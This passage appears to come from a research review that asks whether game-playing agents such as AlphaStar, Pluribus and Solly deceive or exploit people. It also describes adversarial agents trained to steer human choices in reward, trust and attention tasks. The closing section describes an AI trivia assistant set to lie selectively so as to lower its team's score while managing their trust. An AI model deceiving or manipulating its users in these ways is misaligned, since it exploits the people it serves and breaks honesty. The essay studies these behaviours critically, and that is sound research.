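*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting bluffs. It presents Solly, a program that plays Liar's Poker, a game Wall Street traders used to play with the serial numbers on dollar bills. Each player holds some hidden digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, for example "four 2s". The next player either challenges the bid or makes a higher one. If everyone challenges, the bidder can stand by the bid or replace it, once, with a higher one. This rebid makes opponents wonder whether the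 first bid was a bluff, and it can also rescue a player from a losing bid.

Dewey and colleagues trained Solly by self-play on billions of hands, with the method behind DeepNash and a small network. It plays a reduced game, with three or five digits in each hand instead of eight, and it neither searches nor adapts during play. Their human opponents were veterans of the Wall Street games of the 1980s and 1990s. In the results below, winnings are in units per 100 hands, with one standard error:

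| Game | Opponent | Hands | Solly's wins | Solly's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, 3 digits | GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | +19 ± 3 |
| 2 players, 3 digits | OpenAI o3 | 1,000 | 55% | +9 ± 3 |
| 2 players, 3 digits | Humans | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| 2 players, 3 digits | Agent trained to beat Solly | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |
| 2 players, 5 digits | Humans | 100 | 55% | +10 ± 10 |
| 3 players, 3 digits | Two humans | 100 | 54% | +17 ± 15 |

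None of Solly's results against elite human players supports Dewey and colleagues' claim that it defeated them. Each result is within about one standard error of zero, and their own test for the three-player game gives p = 0.27. Solly may be about as good as these players, but 100 hands are too few to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

In the three-player game, Solly rebid in roughly 33 per cent of hands, while the humans each did so in about 8 per cent. Dewey and colleagues interpret this as more bluffing, contrary to what experienced players had long considered the best strategy. But a player can also rebid with a strong hand, after a first bid meant to find out what the others hold. Counting the bluffs would require knowing which digits Solly held each time. The researchers also do not report how often the humans misjudged a rebid, so the figure is evidence of Solly's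 habits but provides very little information about the people it played.

The results against language models are more informative about exploitation. GPT-4.1 and o3 generally treated bids as fair signs of the bidder's hand rather than as possible bluffs. Solly clearly beat both, although it had never trained against a language model and played the same fixed strategy against everyone. An agent can therefore benefit from an opponent's credulity without having learned of it.

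Dewey and colleagues trained a second program to beat Solly. They kept Solly's strategy fixed and let the program play against it for up to a million steps, rewarding whatever worked. The program learned to exploit Solly's weaknesses, but it could not be trained this way against a human player, whose strategy can't be held fixed for a million steps.

### The case for saying that people were deceived

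Park and colleagues count Pluribus among the AI systems that have learned to deceive. Their evidence is a video of one hand, in which the program held weaker cards but made the other players fold with a large bet that would normally indicate strong ones. They also mistakenly describe Pluribus as the first system to reach superhuman level at heads-up (two-player) no-limit hold'em, and say this ability helped it do so. Pluribus played six-player poker, and Libratus had already beaten professionals heads-up in 2017.

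Park and colleagues are right that Pluribus bluffs systematically, as their definition of deception requires, but one hand chosen for a promotional video is poor evidence of this. A better reason to believe it is that a program trained through self-play would have lost money if it had never bluffed, and training would have corrected that.

Bluffing does help an agent win, but the folds in the video give a misleading picture of how. In the one-bet game, a bettor who never bluffs earns 50 units per 100 hands once the caller notices, while one who bluffs at the equilibrium rate earns 75. At equilibrium, the bluffs earn nothing on average because the gains from successful bluffs only offset the losses from failed ones. All of the extra profit comes from opponents who call strong hands because they might be bluffs. A video of players calling and losing to an excellent hand would have shown this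 better.

Players' accounts make a stronger case for deception, particularly in Stratego, though better positional play would leave the same impression. Those who faced Ataraxos said it seemed unnaturally lucky, with its gambles paying off and its opponents making the moves it needed. People often say this about anyone who beats them in a game of hidden information.

They also observed that Ataraxos moves its pieces in ways that make them harder to identify than a human player's, and that it tries bluffs people consider too risky. Experienced players interpret a move by asking what kind of piece a sensible person would move that way. If they believe that nobody would risk a weak piece on a certain attack, they will take the piece for a strong one. A program that has learned nothing about humans, including this convention, would still benefit from the false belief its move produced.

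Nobody has yet shown that this happened, but the Niemeijer games would allow a first test. A researcher could find each position in which Ataraxos advanced a weak hidden piece against a stronger one, record whether Niemeijer retreated, and have a copy of Ataraxos play his side of the position many times. If he retreated much more often than the copy, the bluffs exploited something particular to him or to human players in general. Ataraxos could not learn anything about Niemeijer, but if he also retreated less often in the later games, he was learning what to expect from it.

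## Feints and hidden plans in real-time video games

In *StarCraft II*, a player can feint by marching a few soldiers towards one base while the main army heads for another. Park and colleagues claim that AlphaStar learned to feint and that this helped it beat nearly all human players. It may have learned to feint, but the evidence is thin. The claim that feinting helped it win is based on a paper that never mentions feints and describes a different version of the agent.

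### Why feints pay in StarCraft II

Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for making buildings and soldiers. Players choose one of three "races", Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. A player who loses every building loses the game. Both players act at the same time, and each sees only what their own units can see. Dave Churchill, who reviewed DeepMind's main paper on AlphaStar, told Smithsonian Magazine that much of the strategy is working out what an unseen opponent could and could not have.

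To see why a feint pays, suppose that each side has 20 identical soldiers and that the defender has two bases to protect. The attacker sends 4 soldiers to the northern base in full view and 16 to the southern base through the fog. The defender cannot tell whether the four are the front of a whole army, and so posts 10 soldiers at each base. In a simple model of ranged combat called Lanchester's square law, the larger group wins, and the number of survivors is the square root of the difference between the squares of the two starting numbers:

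- In the south, the attacker wins with √(16² − 10²) ≈ 12 soldiers left.
- In the north, the defender wins with √(10² − 4²) ≈ 9 soldiers left.

The armies started out equal. The attacker now leads by 12 soldiers to 9 and holds the southern base.

If the defender ignores the four soldiers and keeps all 20 of its own in the south, it defeats the attacker's main force there and has 12 soldiers left. But the four in the north can meanwhile wreck an undefended base, so they are both a threat and a distraction. This makes feints hard to identify in a recording.

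Attacks in two places at once also strain a human player's attention, because the screen shows only part of the map in detail. When a player loses a base while looking elsewhere, the cause is overloaded attention rather than deception.

### How AlphaStar learned to play

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaStar, starting with imitation. A neural network learned to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, then trained further on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting agent ranked above 84 per cent of human players online, although it had never been rewarded for winning.

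Human StarCraft II players try to deceive each other, so a network that copies their moves can also copy their feints. If AlphaStar sends out a small force and brings it back, it may be repeating a habit from recordings of human games without having learned that this draws defenders away.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for winning. To keep it close to human play, the researchers also penalised it for departing from the imitation-trained network and, in some games, rewarded it for following a build order taken from a human recording. In a simplified test with one race on one map, an agent trained with all the human data reached a rating of 1,540. An agent trained without any reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent. AlphaStar's tactics therefore can't be credited to self-play alone, unlike those of DeepNash and Ataraxos.

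Using the opponent's view of the game in training might have made feints easier for AlphaStar to learn. Alongside the network that chose moves, the researchers trained an estimate of the agent's chance of winning, based on both players' views. If a decoy drew the opponent's army to the wrong base, the estimate could rise immediately, and training could reinforce the decoy without waiting for the end of the game. In one test, removing the opponent's view cut the agent's win rate from 82 to 22 per cent. The agent did not have the opponent's view when it played people. The researchers used it to make training more reliable and did not examine particular tactics, so the idea that it helped AlphaStar learn any feints is a guess.

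The agents played their training games in what DeepMind calls a league, which had three kinds of member:

- *Main agents*, one for each race, had to beat everyone. They spent 35 per cent of their games on self-play and most of the rest on earlier members of the league.
- *Main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the current main agents.
- *League exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

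When a main exploiter could beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or when it ran out of time, a frozen copy of it joined the league. The exploiter then went back to the imitation-trained network and started again. The main agents had to keep playing the frozen copies, and they met the most troublesome opponents most often. By default, the chance of drawing a given past opponent was proportional to

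(1 − x)ᵖ

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p sets how strongly training concentrates on the hard ones. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats nine times in ten. The league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

The league's "exploiter" agents exploited other agents to make the main agents harder to exploit. No human played in the league, so AlphaStar could have learned to profit from human errors only indirectly. Every agent began as an imitation of human players, and some may have kept human weaknesses that the others could learn to exploit. That makes AlphaStar a better candidate for exploiting human biases than an agent trained purely by self-play, but a researcher would still have to show that a particular tactic works because of a particular bias. Vinyals and colleagues did not set out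 to do this.

### Two versions, two sets of matches

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. DeepMind announced the results in *AlphaStar* (2019) in January 2019, and on the same day MaNa won a live game against a new prototype, which made the often-quoted overall score 10–1. TLO played Protoss, although he specialises in Zerg.

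That summer a retrained AlphaStar played on Battle.net, the game's official online service. DeepMind used anonymous accounts, and opponents had agreed in advance that they might meet the agent. The main differences were these:

| | Matches with TLO and MaNa | Final online games |
|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Whole map, except in the last game | One screen at a time, through a camera |
| Limit on actions | Looser | 22 agent actions in any 5 seconds |
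| Races and maps | Protoss against Protoss, one map | All three races, four maps |
| Opponents | Two professionals | High-ranking players who did not know which opponent was AlphaStar |
| Result for AlphaStar | 10 wins, 1 loss | 61 wins in 90 games |

DeepMind stopped an earlier round of online games after 50 of a planned 60 because players had worked out which account was AlphaStar's. For the final round, it spread the games over several accounts to keep the agent hidden.

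### Where the feint claim comes from

Park and colleagues write that AlphaStar's game data show that it learned to send forces somewhere as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. They cite an article that Kelsey Piper wrote for Vox in January 2019. Its opening, which pbokelly (2019) quotes in *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*, describes the live demonstration and the score. The article was out by the day after the event, which left very little time for anyone to analyse the agent's troop movements, so it is weak evidence for a claim about what the game data show.

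DeepMind's own accounts don't support the claim. The January post doesn't mention feints, and the paper by Vinyals and colleagues mentions neither feints nor deception. The nearest thing in the post is a strategy that emerged during training, in which an agent sacrificed two flying units called Oracles to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy. That raid works even if the opponent understands exactly what is happening, so it doesn't depend on deception.

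The recordings are a better source. DeepMind released recordings of all 11 games with TLO and MaNa, and later of every game that AlphaStar played online. A *StarCraft II* recording lists both players' commands, so the game can replay the whole match. A researcher could find each small force that marched out and turned back, and see whether the human's army moved to meet it. This would be evidence of a misleading signal and a change in what the human did, which are two of the five steps needed to show that an agent exploited a human weakness. It would not show what the human believed, whether the agent gained from the change, or whether the trick depended on a human tendency.

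Even the signal would remain uncertain, because researchers can tell a feint from an abandoned attack only by having the trained agent replay the position. Vinyals and colleagues list recordings, pseudocode and the network's design among the public materials, but not the trained networks.

The online games allow one useful comparison, because DeepMind entered AlphaStar at three stages of training: after imitation alone, partway through the league, and at the end. If the imitation-only agent sent out and recalled small forces as often as the final one, the behaviour probably came from human players. If the final agent did it much more, reinforcement learning probably encouraged it. The comparison would be rough, because the weaker agent also faced weaker opponents, but it needs only the published recordings.

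AlphaStar may well have feinted, since it learned from people who feint and a feint can help a player win. But the cited sources contain no count of its feints and no measurement of how people responded to them.

### Speed, sight and surprise

Besides feints, another possible explanation for AlphaStar's wins is speed, which critics raised most often after the January announcement. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. It concluded that the agent had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. It qualified this a few days later, noting that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

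Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, published by the research group AI Impacts, compared what the players were doing when they acted fastest. In the second game against MaNa, the human player peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar at 495. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, while directing individual units, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies and lifting others off the ground to disable them.

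Korzekwa then compared AlphaStar's combat speed with that of professionals in 15 recorded games against each other. The professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and he could not confidently identify anyone above 400 to 450 after excluding repeated clicks and orders unrelated to the fight. One professional won with a peak of only 215. AlphaStar's lowest peak in its wins over MaNa was just under 500, and it wasted none of those actions. Korzekwa concluded that the agent's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

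He acknowledged that he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, that he is not an expert at the game, and that his software could misplace events by a few seconds. But the gap between 350 and 500 is wide, and the better argument is about what the actions were for. An average over a whole match doesn't show what happens in the few seconds that decide a battle.

The agent's view of the map matters even more to a claim about feints. In its first ten games, AlphaStar received information about every visible unit on the map, while TLO and MaNa had to move a camera. Fog still hid enemy units that AlphaStar's own troops could not see. DeepMind said that a version with a camera became almost as strong on DeepMind's internal rankings. Korzekwa thinks the whole-map view was probably a significant advantage because it helped AlphaStar control units in several places at once, which it did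 to great effect against MaNa.

An agent that can see the whole map at once has less need to feint. It can make two real attacks and control both fully, while the human can watch only one of them properly. A spectator who sees the human defend the wrong base might mistake the other attack for a feint. When the camera version played MaNa, Korzekwa thought it seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its forces. We would expect this change if part of what looked like misdirection depended on seeing the whole map. But this was a single game, and the camera version had only half as much training as the agents that beat MaNa, so it cannot settle the matter.

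The third explanation is that the professionals had never seen anyone play the way AlphaStar did. It built unusually large numbers of workers and of Stalkers, a basic Protoss fighting unit. The AI researcher Vanessa Volz, quoted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, said it was unclear whether this amounted to "out-thinking or rather out-surprising the human player". TLO said the agent had shown him strategies he had not thought of.

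Surprise can produce false beliefs. A player who sees an unfamiliar army may guess wrongly about what is coming next, much as Stratego players may misread Ataraxos because it takes risks that people avoid. But under Park and colleagues' definition, this is deception only if the false belief is a means to the agent's success. If an army of Stalkers wins because it is strong and well controlled, the opponent's confusion is only a by-product.

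The format of the matches made this confusion worse, because TLO and MaNa faced a different agent with different habits in each game. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind’s AI Shows Itself to Be a World-Beating World Builder*, TLO adjusted his strategy to counter the first agent's favourite moves, but the later agents played differently. Niemeijer, by contrast, had 20 games in which to learn what a move by Ataraxos usually meant. The *StarCraft* format was nearly ideal for an agent attempting a feint, but it made it very hard to learn whether people would keep falling for the same one.

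### Did feints earn AlphaStar its ranking?

Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's rating put it above 99.8 per cent of the about 90,000 people who were active enough on the European server to have a rank. Park and colleagues say that the ability to feint helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8 per cent of active human players, but it did not play most of those people. DeepMind calculated the agent's final ratings, one for each race, from the 90 games in the table.

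More seriously, the two halves of the claim concern different agents. Piper wrote about the January version, but the agent that earned the ranking came from a new league. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an October post with the same main title as the first, explains that this league started only from imitation-trained agents and used none from earlier experiments. The new agents would therefore have had to rediscover any feint that the January agents had discovered for themselves, or copy it from people.

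The changes to the interface also weaken the case for carrying conclusions from one version to the other. Under the new limit of 22 agent actions in five seconds, each action could count as up to three in the game's own speed measure, so the theoretical ceiling was 792 actions per minute. In practice AlphaStar stayed well below the human extremes:

| Effective actions per minute, range across the three races | AlphaStar | Human players |
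|---|---|---|
| Average | 183–211 | 165–205 |
| Maximum | 571–823 | 873–4,166 |

Human players' maximum action rates are a poor measure of skill, since a player can issue dozens of identical orders by holding down a key. In recordings from players who believed they had played against the new AlphaStar, Korzekwa found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, none of them during combat.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different speed limits, in the same simplified setting as the test of human data:

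| Speed allowed, compared with the normal limit | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the agent's allowed rate of actions made almost no difference, and removing the limit made the agent worse. The researchers suggest that a faster agent spends more of its training refining its control of units in battle and less learning varied strategies. These results are good evidence that the later AlphaStar did not depend on extreme speed, but weaker evidence about games against people, because the opponents in this test were other agents, which don't tire or lose track of a battle as a person does.

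The agent kept some advantages under the new interface. It could still see facts that people have to remember or infer, such as upgrades to an enemy's armour, and it could select any set of units directly. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits, said that playing against the agent felt very fair, but he also co-wrote the paper. Liu (2021) drew on a reproduction of the system's code in *Rethinking of AlphaStar* and still treated the fairness of the matches as an open question.

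Although speed mattered less, the tests do not show how much feints contributed to the agent's success. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of removing human data, exploiters, parts of the network and the opponent's view during training, but they did not remove feints or hide them from the opponent. Imitation alone put the agent above 84 per cent of players. The league raised that to 99.8 per cent, but it could have improved anything from the timing of attacks to the management of workers.

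### How people exploited AlphaStar

The clearest evidence of one side exploiting the other's habits in these matches concerns the human player, not the agent. After losing 5–0, MaNa told DeepMind that he had realised how much his own play relied on "forcing mistakes and being able to exploit human reactions". Strong human players evidently have a working knowledge of human biases, but it was less useful against an agent that didn't react like a person.

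In the live game, MaNa found a weakness that a person would probably not have had. When he harassed AlphaStar with small, disruptive raids, the agent failed to manage its units sensibly. Korzekwa attributes the loss mostly to the agent's difficulty with the camera and its short training. But he could not rule out that the ten earlier winning agents had the same flaw and that MaNa needed a few games to find it.

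This possibility is worth taking seriously because an agent in the league learns to handle a tactic by losing to it, and it meets only tactics that other agents have used. If none of them had learned to harass as MaNa did, a main agent could become the strongest player in the league without learning to defend against it. Exploiters reduce this risk by searching for weaknesses, but they search by trial and error, starting from human play, and can miss weaknesses that a professional finds quickly.

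Players who suspected that they had faced AlphaStar online posted recordings of similar flaws. Their opponent trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy, or kept to a plan that was clearly failing. The Dutch player Lowko beat an opponent that flew workers into his base to fight his units when the game was already lost. He later saw in the recording that it had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts good players use to select their troops.

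These oddities are a reason to be careful about reading plans into an agent's movements. In the recordings, the agent sometimes seems to do strange and useless things. Someone who believed that Lowko's opponent was human might take the flying workers for a last-minute diversion. A small force that marches out and comes back could also be one of these useless actions rather than a feint.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the online games do not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. This also limits the evidence on deception. Opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and had little chance to study it, so a feint that worked once on each of them might have stopped working by the third game.

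### Team games: Dota 2 and Capture the Flag

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five compete, and each player controls one character, called a hero. Players often deceive opponents by baiting, in which one hero stands in an exposed position to invite an attack while teammates wait out of sight. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for this game, controls all five heroes on a team. An early version beat the professional player Dendi one-on-one in 2017, and Vinyals and colleagues report that the full team later defeated a professional team and 99.4 per cent of online players.

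Like AlphaStar's ranking, that percentage measures playing strength. The comparison with people is also less direct than in AlphaStar's later games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that OpenAI Five played with simplified rules and a restricted set of heroes, used some hand-coded behaviour, and did not have to view the game through a camera.

OpenAI Five's rewards would complicate any study of baiting. OpenAI's researchers designed them by hand, whereas AlphaStar's main reward came from the final result. If a hand-designed scheme rewards an agent for each enemy hero it defeats, the agent could learn to lure enemies into ambushes even in games where this does nothing to help the team win. To find out whether people were deceived, a researcher would need to compare positions where the human team could see the waiting heroes with positions where it could not. If the humans attacked the exposed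 hero only when the others were hidden, the bait worked by creating a false belief about the danger. Equally frequent attacks in both cases would mean that they had misjudged the fight for some other reason.

DeepMind's agents for the Capture the Flag mode of *Quake III Arena*, a first-person shooting game, reached human level. DeepMind trained a population of agents against each other and used an evolutionary process to adjust the intermediate rewards that guided each one's learning. Two teams try to steal each other's flag, so a player can feint by running at the flag to draw defenders while a teammate comes in from another side. But if both runners are close enough to take the flag, the defenders face two real threats, and they may leave one unguarded because they are overloaded rather than deceived.

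In 2025, Chua and colleagues measured how fair, toxic and trustworthy *StarCraft II* players found a superhuman opponent. They did not record where the players expected its next attack, so the study cannot show whether any feint misled them.

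## Agents trained on a model of human choices

Matching pennies is simple enough to show directly whether a machine exploits human habits. Two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins a point if the choices are the same and loses a point if they differ. If a machine plays the matcher and predicts the human's choice with accuracy p, its average gain per round is

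p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

An accuracy of 60 per cent therefore earns 0.2 points a round, or 20 points in 100 rounds. A person who tosses a coin for every choice holds any machine to 50 per cent accuracy and a gain of zero. A win at poker or *StarCraft II* can come from good cards or fast reactions, but these play no part in this game, so a machine that keeps winning over several hundred rounds has almost certainly found a pattern in the person's choices.

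### Machines that guess the next choice

Engineers at Bell Laboratories built such machines in the 1950s. Hagelbarger's *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) describes a relay machine that played a penny-matching game against people and other machines. Claude Shannon built another and described it in a memorandum, which *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* dates to March 1953.

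Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes Shannon's account of how his machine worked. The machine looked for patterns in what the player did after winning or losing two plays in a row, and predicted that the player would do the same the next time. For example, it could detect a tendency to switch after two losses. Unless the player had repeated a pattern at least twice, it chose at random.

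These machines can win because people are bad at choosing randomly. Satat writes in *Mind Reader*, a student project that rebuilt the game, that people find it extremely hard to produce a sequence in which each choice is independent of the ones before. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* makes the same point about rock-paper-scissors, where the only strategy guaranteed to avoid exploitation is to choose randomly among the three moves with equal probability.

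Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, tested a modern guessing program on 52 students at Zhejiang University. Each student played 300 rounds for money and knew that the opponent was a program. The program combined several simple predictors, each using a fixed number of past moves. For example, a predictor with a memory of two counted what the student had played after "paper, scissors" and predicted the most common next move. Before each round, the program checked which predictor had scored best over the last few rounds and played the move that predictor recommended. For 41 students, it used five predictors and judged them on the last five rounds. For the other 11, it used ten predictors and the last ten rounds.

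The program beat more than 95 per cent of the students. Its average lead after 300 rounds (wins minus losses) was about 37 with five predictors and 36 with ten. That is roughly 0.12 points a round, the same as a matching-pennies machine would score by predicting correctly 56 per cent of the time. Against a truly random player, the lead after 300 rounds would fall between −28 and +28 about 95 per cent of the time, so luck could explain one such result but not 50. In the most lopsided session, the program won 198 rounds and lost 47.

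Most of this gain came from the order of people's moves. The students played rock slightly too often, about 107 times in 300, against 96 for paper and 97 for scissors. A program that exploited only this preference, by playing paper every time, would have won about 10 more rounds than it lost. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (2016) also found that people overplay rock and change their moves predictably after losing. The computer in that study played the equilibrium mix, so these habits did not worsen the players' results on average.

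It is less clear whether switching between predictors helped. Wang and colleagues report how each predictor would have scored alone against the 11 students who played a program combining ten of them. The predictors with memories of two, three, four and five moves would each have averaged between 38 and 48, more than the combined program's 36. But these scores are based on moves the students made against the combined program, and the students might have played differently against a single predictor.

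The program exploited human bias without deceiving anyone. It sent no misleading signal, and it started each session knowing nothing about people in general.

### Training an adversary against a simulated person

A guessing machine takes a person's habits as they come. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built agents that influence what a person does next. They followed the same three steps for each of three tasks:

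1. They collected choices from people doing the task without an adversary, and trained a recurrent neural network to predict each next choice. A recurrent network carries an internal memory from one step to the next, so its predictions can reflect everything the person has done and seen so far. Dezfouli and colleagues call it the learner model.
2. They froze the learner model and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. The adversary controlled part of the task, such as the rewards, and scored whenever the simulated person did what it was trying to bring about.
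3. They let the trained adversary loose on new people. In two of the tasks, the learner model followed the real person's choices and passed its memory to the adversary, which used it to decide what to do next.

Training directly against people would have taken far too long, because the adversary needed so many games. The learner models were small, with between 3 and 10 memory cells each, according to Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. The participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk for a base payment of 40 cents.

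| Task | Adversary's goal | People tested | Baseline | Result with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | More choices of one chosen square | 157 | 50% | 70% |
| Withholding a key press | More errors | 139 | 9.5 errors | 11.7 errors |
| Trust game, selfish version | Highest earnings for itself | 209 | Random repayments | Significantly higher earnings |
| Trust game, fair version | Equal earnings for both | 155 | Random repayments | Significantly smaller gap |

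**Choosing between two squares.** On each of 100 trials, a participant picked the left or right square and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it could not reward only the target square.

Both squares carried the same number of rewards, so Dezfouli and colleagues used a theoretical baseline of 50 per cent rather than one measured in a control group. People chose the target square 70 per cent of the time. The learner model was trained on data from 484 people in an earlier study. In simulations against the adversary, this model chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time.

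The adversary relied on people's tendency to return to an option that has just rewarded them, and on their never seeing the rewards on the option they didn't choose. In simulations, it began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the simulated person consistently chose that square, it rewarded the choice only occasionally, which was enough to maintain the preference. It used up the other square's 25 rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose that square. If the person began to switch away from the target, it briefly rewarded the target more often.

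Some simulated people tended to try the other square once, get no reward and go straight back. The adversary placed a reward there each time, just after they had left.

A further comparison gives the best evidence that the adversary had learned something about people in particular. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a Q-learner, a standard program that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and usually picks the higher one. They then swapped the opponents:

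| Average choice of the target | Against simulated people | Against Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary trained on human data | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Adversary trained on Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its effect when used against the other kind of learner. This suggests that the adversaries did not rely on a weakness shared by all opponents that follow rewards. The comparison used simulated human players, so it would be worth testing the Q-learner's adversary on real participants.

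The adversary changed what people chose, but the 70 per cent result does not show that they lost anything as a result. A person who picked the same square 100 times would collect exactly 25 smileys, which is also the average for a person who picked at random.

**Withholding a key press.** Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind, which made up 90 per cent, and do nothing for the rare kind. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes, not their number, and had no information about the participant.

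Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 770 people who saw the rare shapes at random times. Those people became more likely to press the bar wrongly as the session went on. The adversary therefore moved rare shapes towards the end, but kept them spread out, because a cluster would have made people more careful. The average number of errors rose by about a quarter, from 9.5 to 11.7.

The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, with or without the adversary. This removed people who weren't paying attention, but it could also have removed those the adversary affected most, so the true effect may be somewhat larger.

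In the trust game, a human investor received 20 units in each of ten rounds and decided how many to send to the trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled sum. The learner model was trained on the choices of 232 people who had played against random repayments. They generally invested more after a generous repayment.

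The selfish adversary used this tendency. It made large repayments in the early rounds, then cut them sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. When a player invested very little at the start, it returned up to 75 per cent to encourage larger investments.

The fair adversary also made large early repayments to build trust, but later it repaid enough to even out the earnings. For example, when a person invested 10 of their 20 units, it received 30 and returned about a third, leaving each side with 20.

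The selfish adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee, but the random trustee is easy to beat. It returns half of the tripled sum on average, so it keeps 1.5 units for every unit invested. A trustee that always returned 25 per cent would keep 2.25 units, and would earn more than the random trustee unless people cut their investments by more than a third. Researchers would have to compare the adversary with a simple rule like this one to find out how much it gained from building trust first.

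### Which of these tasks involve deception?

In the key-pressing task, the adversary steered participants without needing them to believe anything false. Participants made more errors because the adversary showed them the rare shapes when their attention had slipped.

The selfish trustee comes closest to deception as Park and colleagues define it. Its early repayments suggest that it will keep repaying, and they work only if the investor acts on that expectation. The trustee made these repayments systematically, and people responded by investing. But the experiment did not record what investors expected to get back, so it provides no direct evidence that they held a false belief.

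Whether the trustee exploited a bias is also debatable. Trusting a partner who has repaid you is usually sensible, and a person who never did so would miss most of the gains from dealing with honest partners. Sending money in the tenth round is harder to defend, because the trustee then has no reason to repay.

The two squares are a borderline case of deception. A participant who concluded that the target gave a reward more often when chosen may well have been right, because the adversary tried to make that happen. The false belief would be that the other square had few rewards, when it had just as many as the target. Some participants probably believed this, but others may have kept choosing the target out of habit without comparing the two.

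### Can the manipulation be seen in a person's choices?

George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, studied adversaries in the two-option and key-pressing tasks with even smaller networks, which had four memory units. A network this small is easier to analyse. A researcher can feed it the same event repeatedly, such as "chose the first option, got no reward", and see where its preference settles. George and colleagues call this settled preference a fixed point and measure it in logits, the logarithm of the odds.

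They found that this no-reward fixed point moved from −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under an adversary, or from about 44 to 75 per cent when expressed as probabilities. They conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of how people decide, rather than nudging them one choice at a time. They also propose an audit in which a regulator or company would fit a small network to each user's choices and flag anyone whose fixed point had drifted outside the normal range.

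The fixed points do not require so strong a conclusion. A network fitted to choices made under an adversary was trained on a different set of rewards, and that alone could make its model of a person differ even if the person's habits had not changed. The audit has a related problem, because an honest service that improved one of its options would also shift its users' preferences. An auditor would need to know what rewards the users had received before treating the drift as manipulation.

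George and colleagues also report that a person's starting point predicts their susceptibility (correlation −0.60, slope −0.86). If susceptibility means the change from that starting point, random errors in measuring the starting point would by themselves produce a negative correlation and a slope near −1. Measuring the starting point twice and using one measurement to predict the change from the other would remove this effect.

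Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied Dezfouli's method to language models, training adversaries against models of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Without an adversary, most of these language models settled on one option soon after it gave a reward and rarely left it, whereas people kept switching, so an adversary for language models has different habits to exploit.

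### An assistant that chooses when to lie

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that gives people false answers, whereas the adversary in the trust game misled people by repaying them. The study had 75 university students play 25 rounds of a trivia game in 25 teams of three, each with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered a question individually, saw the assistant's answer, talked it over and divided points among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. The division of points therefore measured how far the players trusted the assistant in each round.

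For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75 per cent of the time. For the last 15 its goal was to lower the team's score, and the players did not know this. A lie could cost the team points at once but also damage the assistant's reputation, which would make later lies less effective. The assistant therefore planned ahead, using one of two models of how people's trust changes:

- The *cognitive model* came from earlier psychological research. It treats trust as a quantity that rises with each correct answer and falls with each wrong one. If right and wrong answers count equally, an assistant with 8 right and 2 wrong has an average trust of (1 + 8)/(2 + 8 + 2) = 0.75, and one more wrong answer lowers this to 0.69. The real model estimates how much each kind of answer counts, and sets trust in the assistant against trust in the other players.
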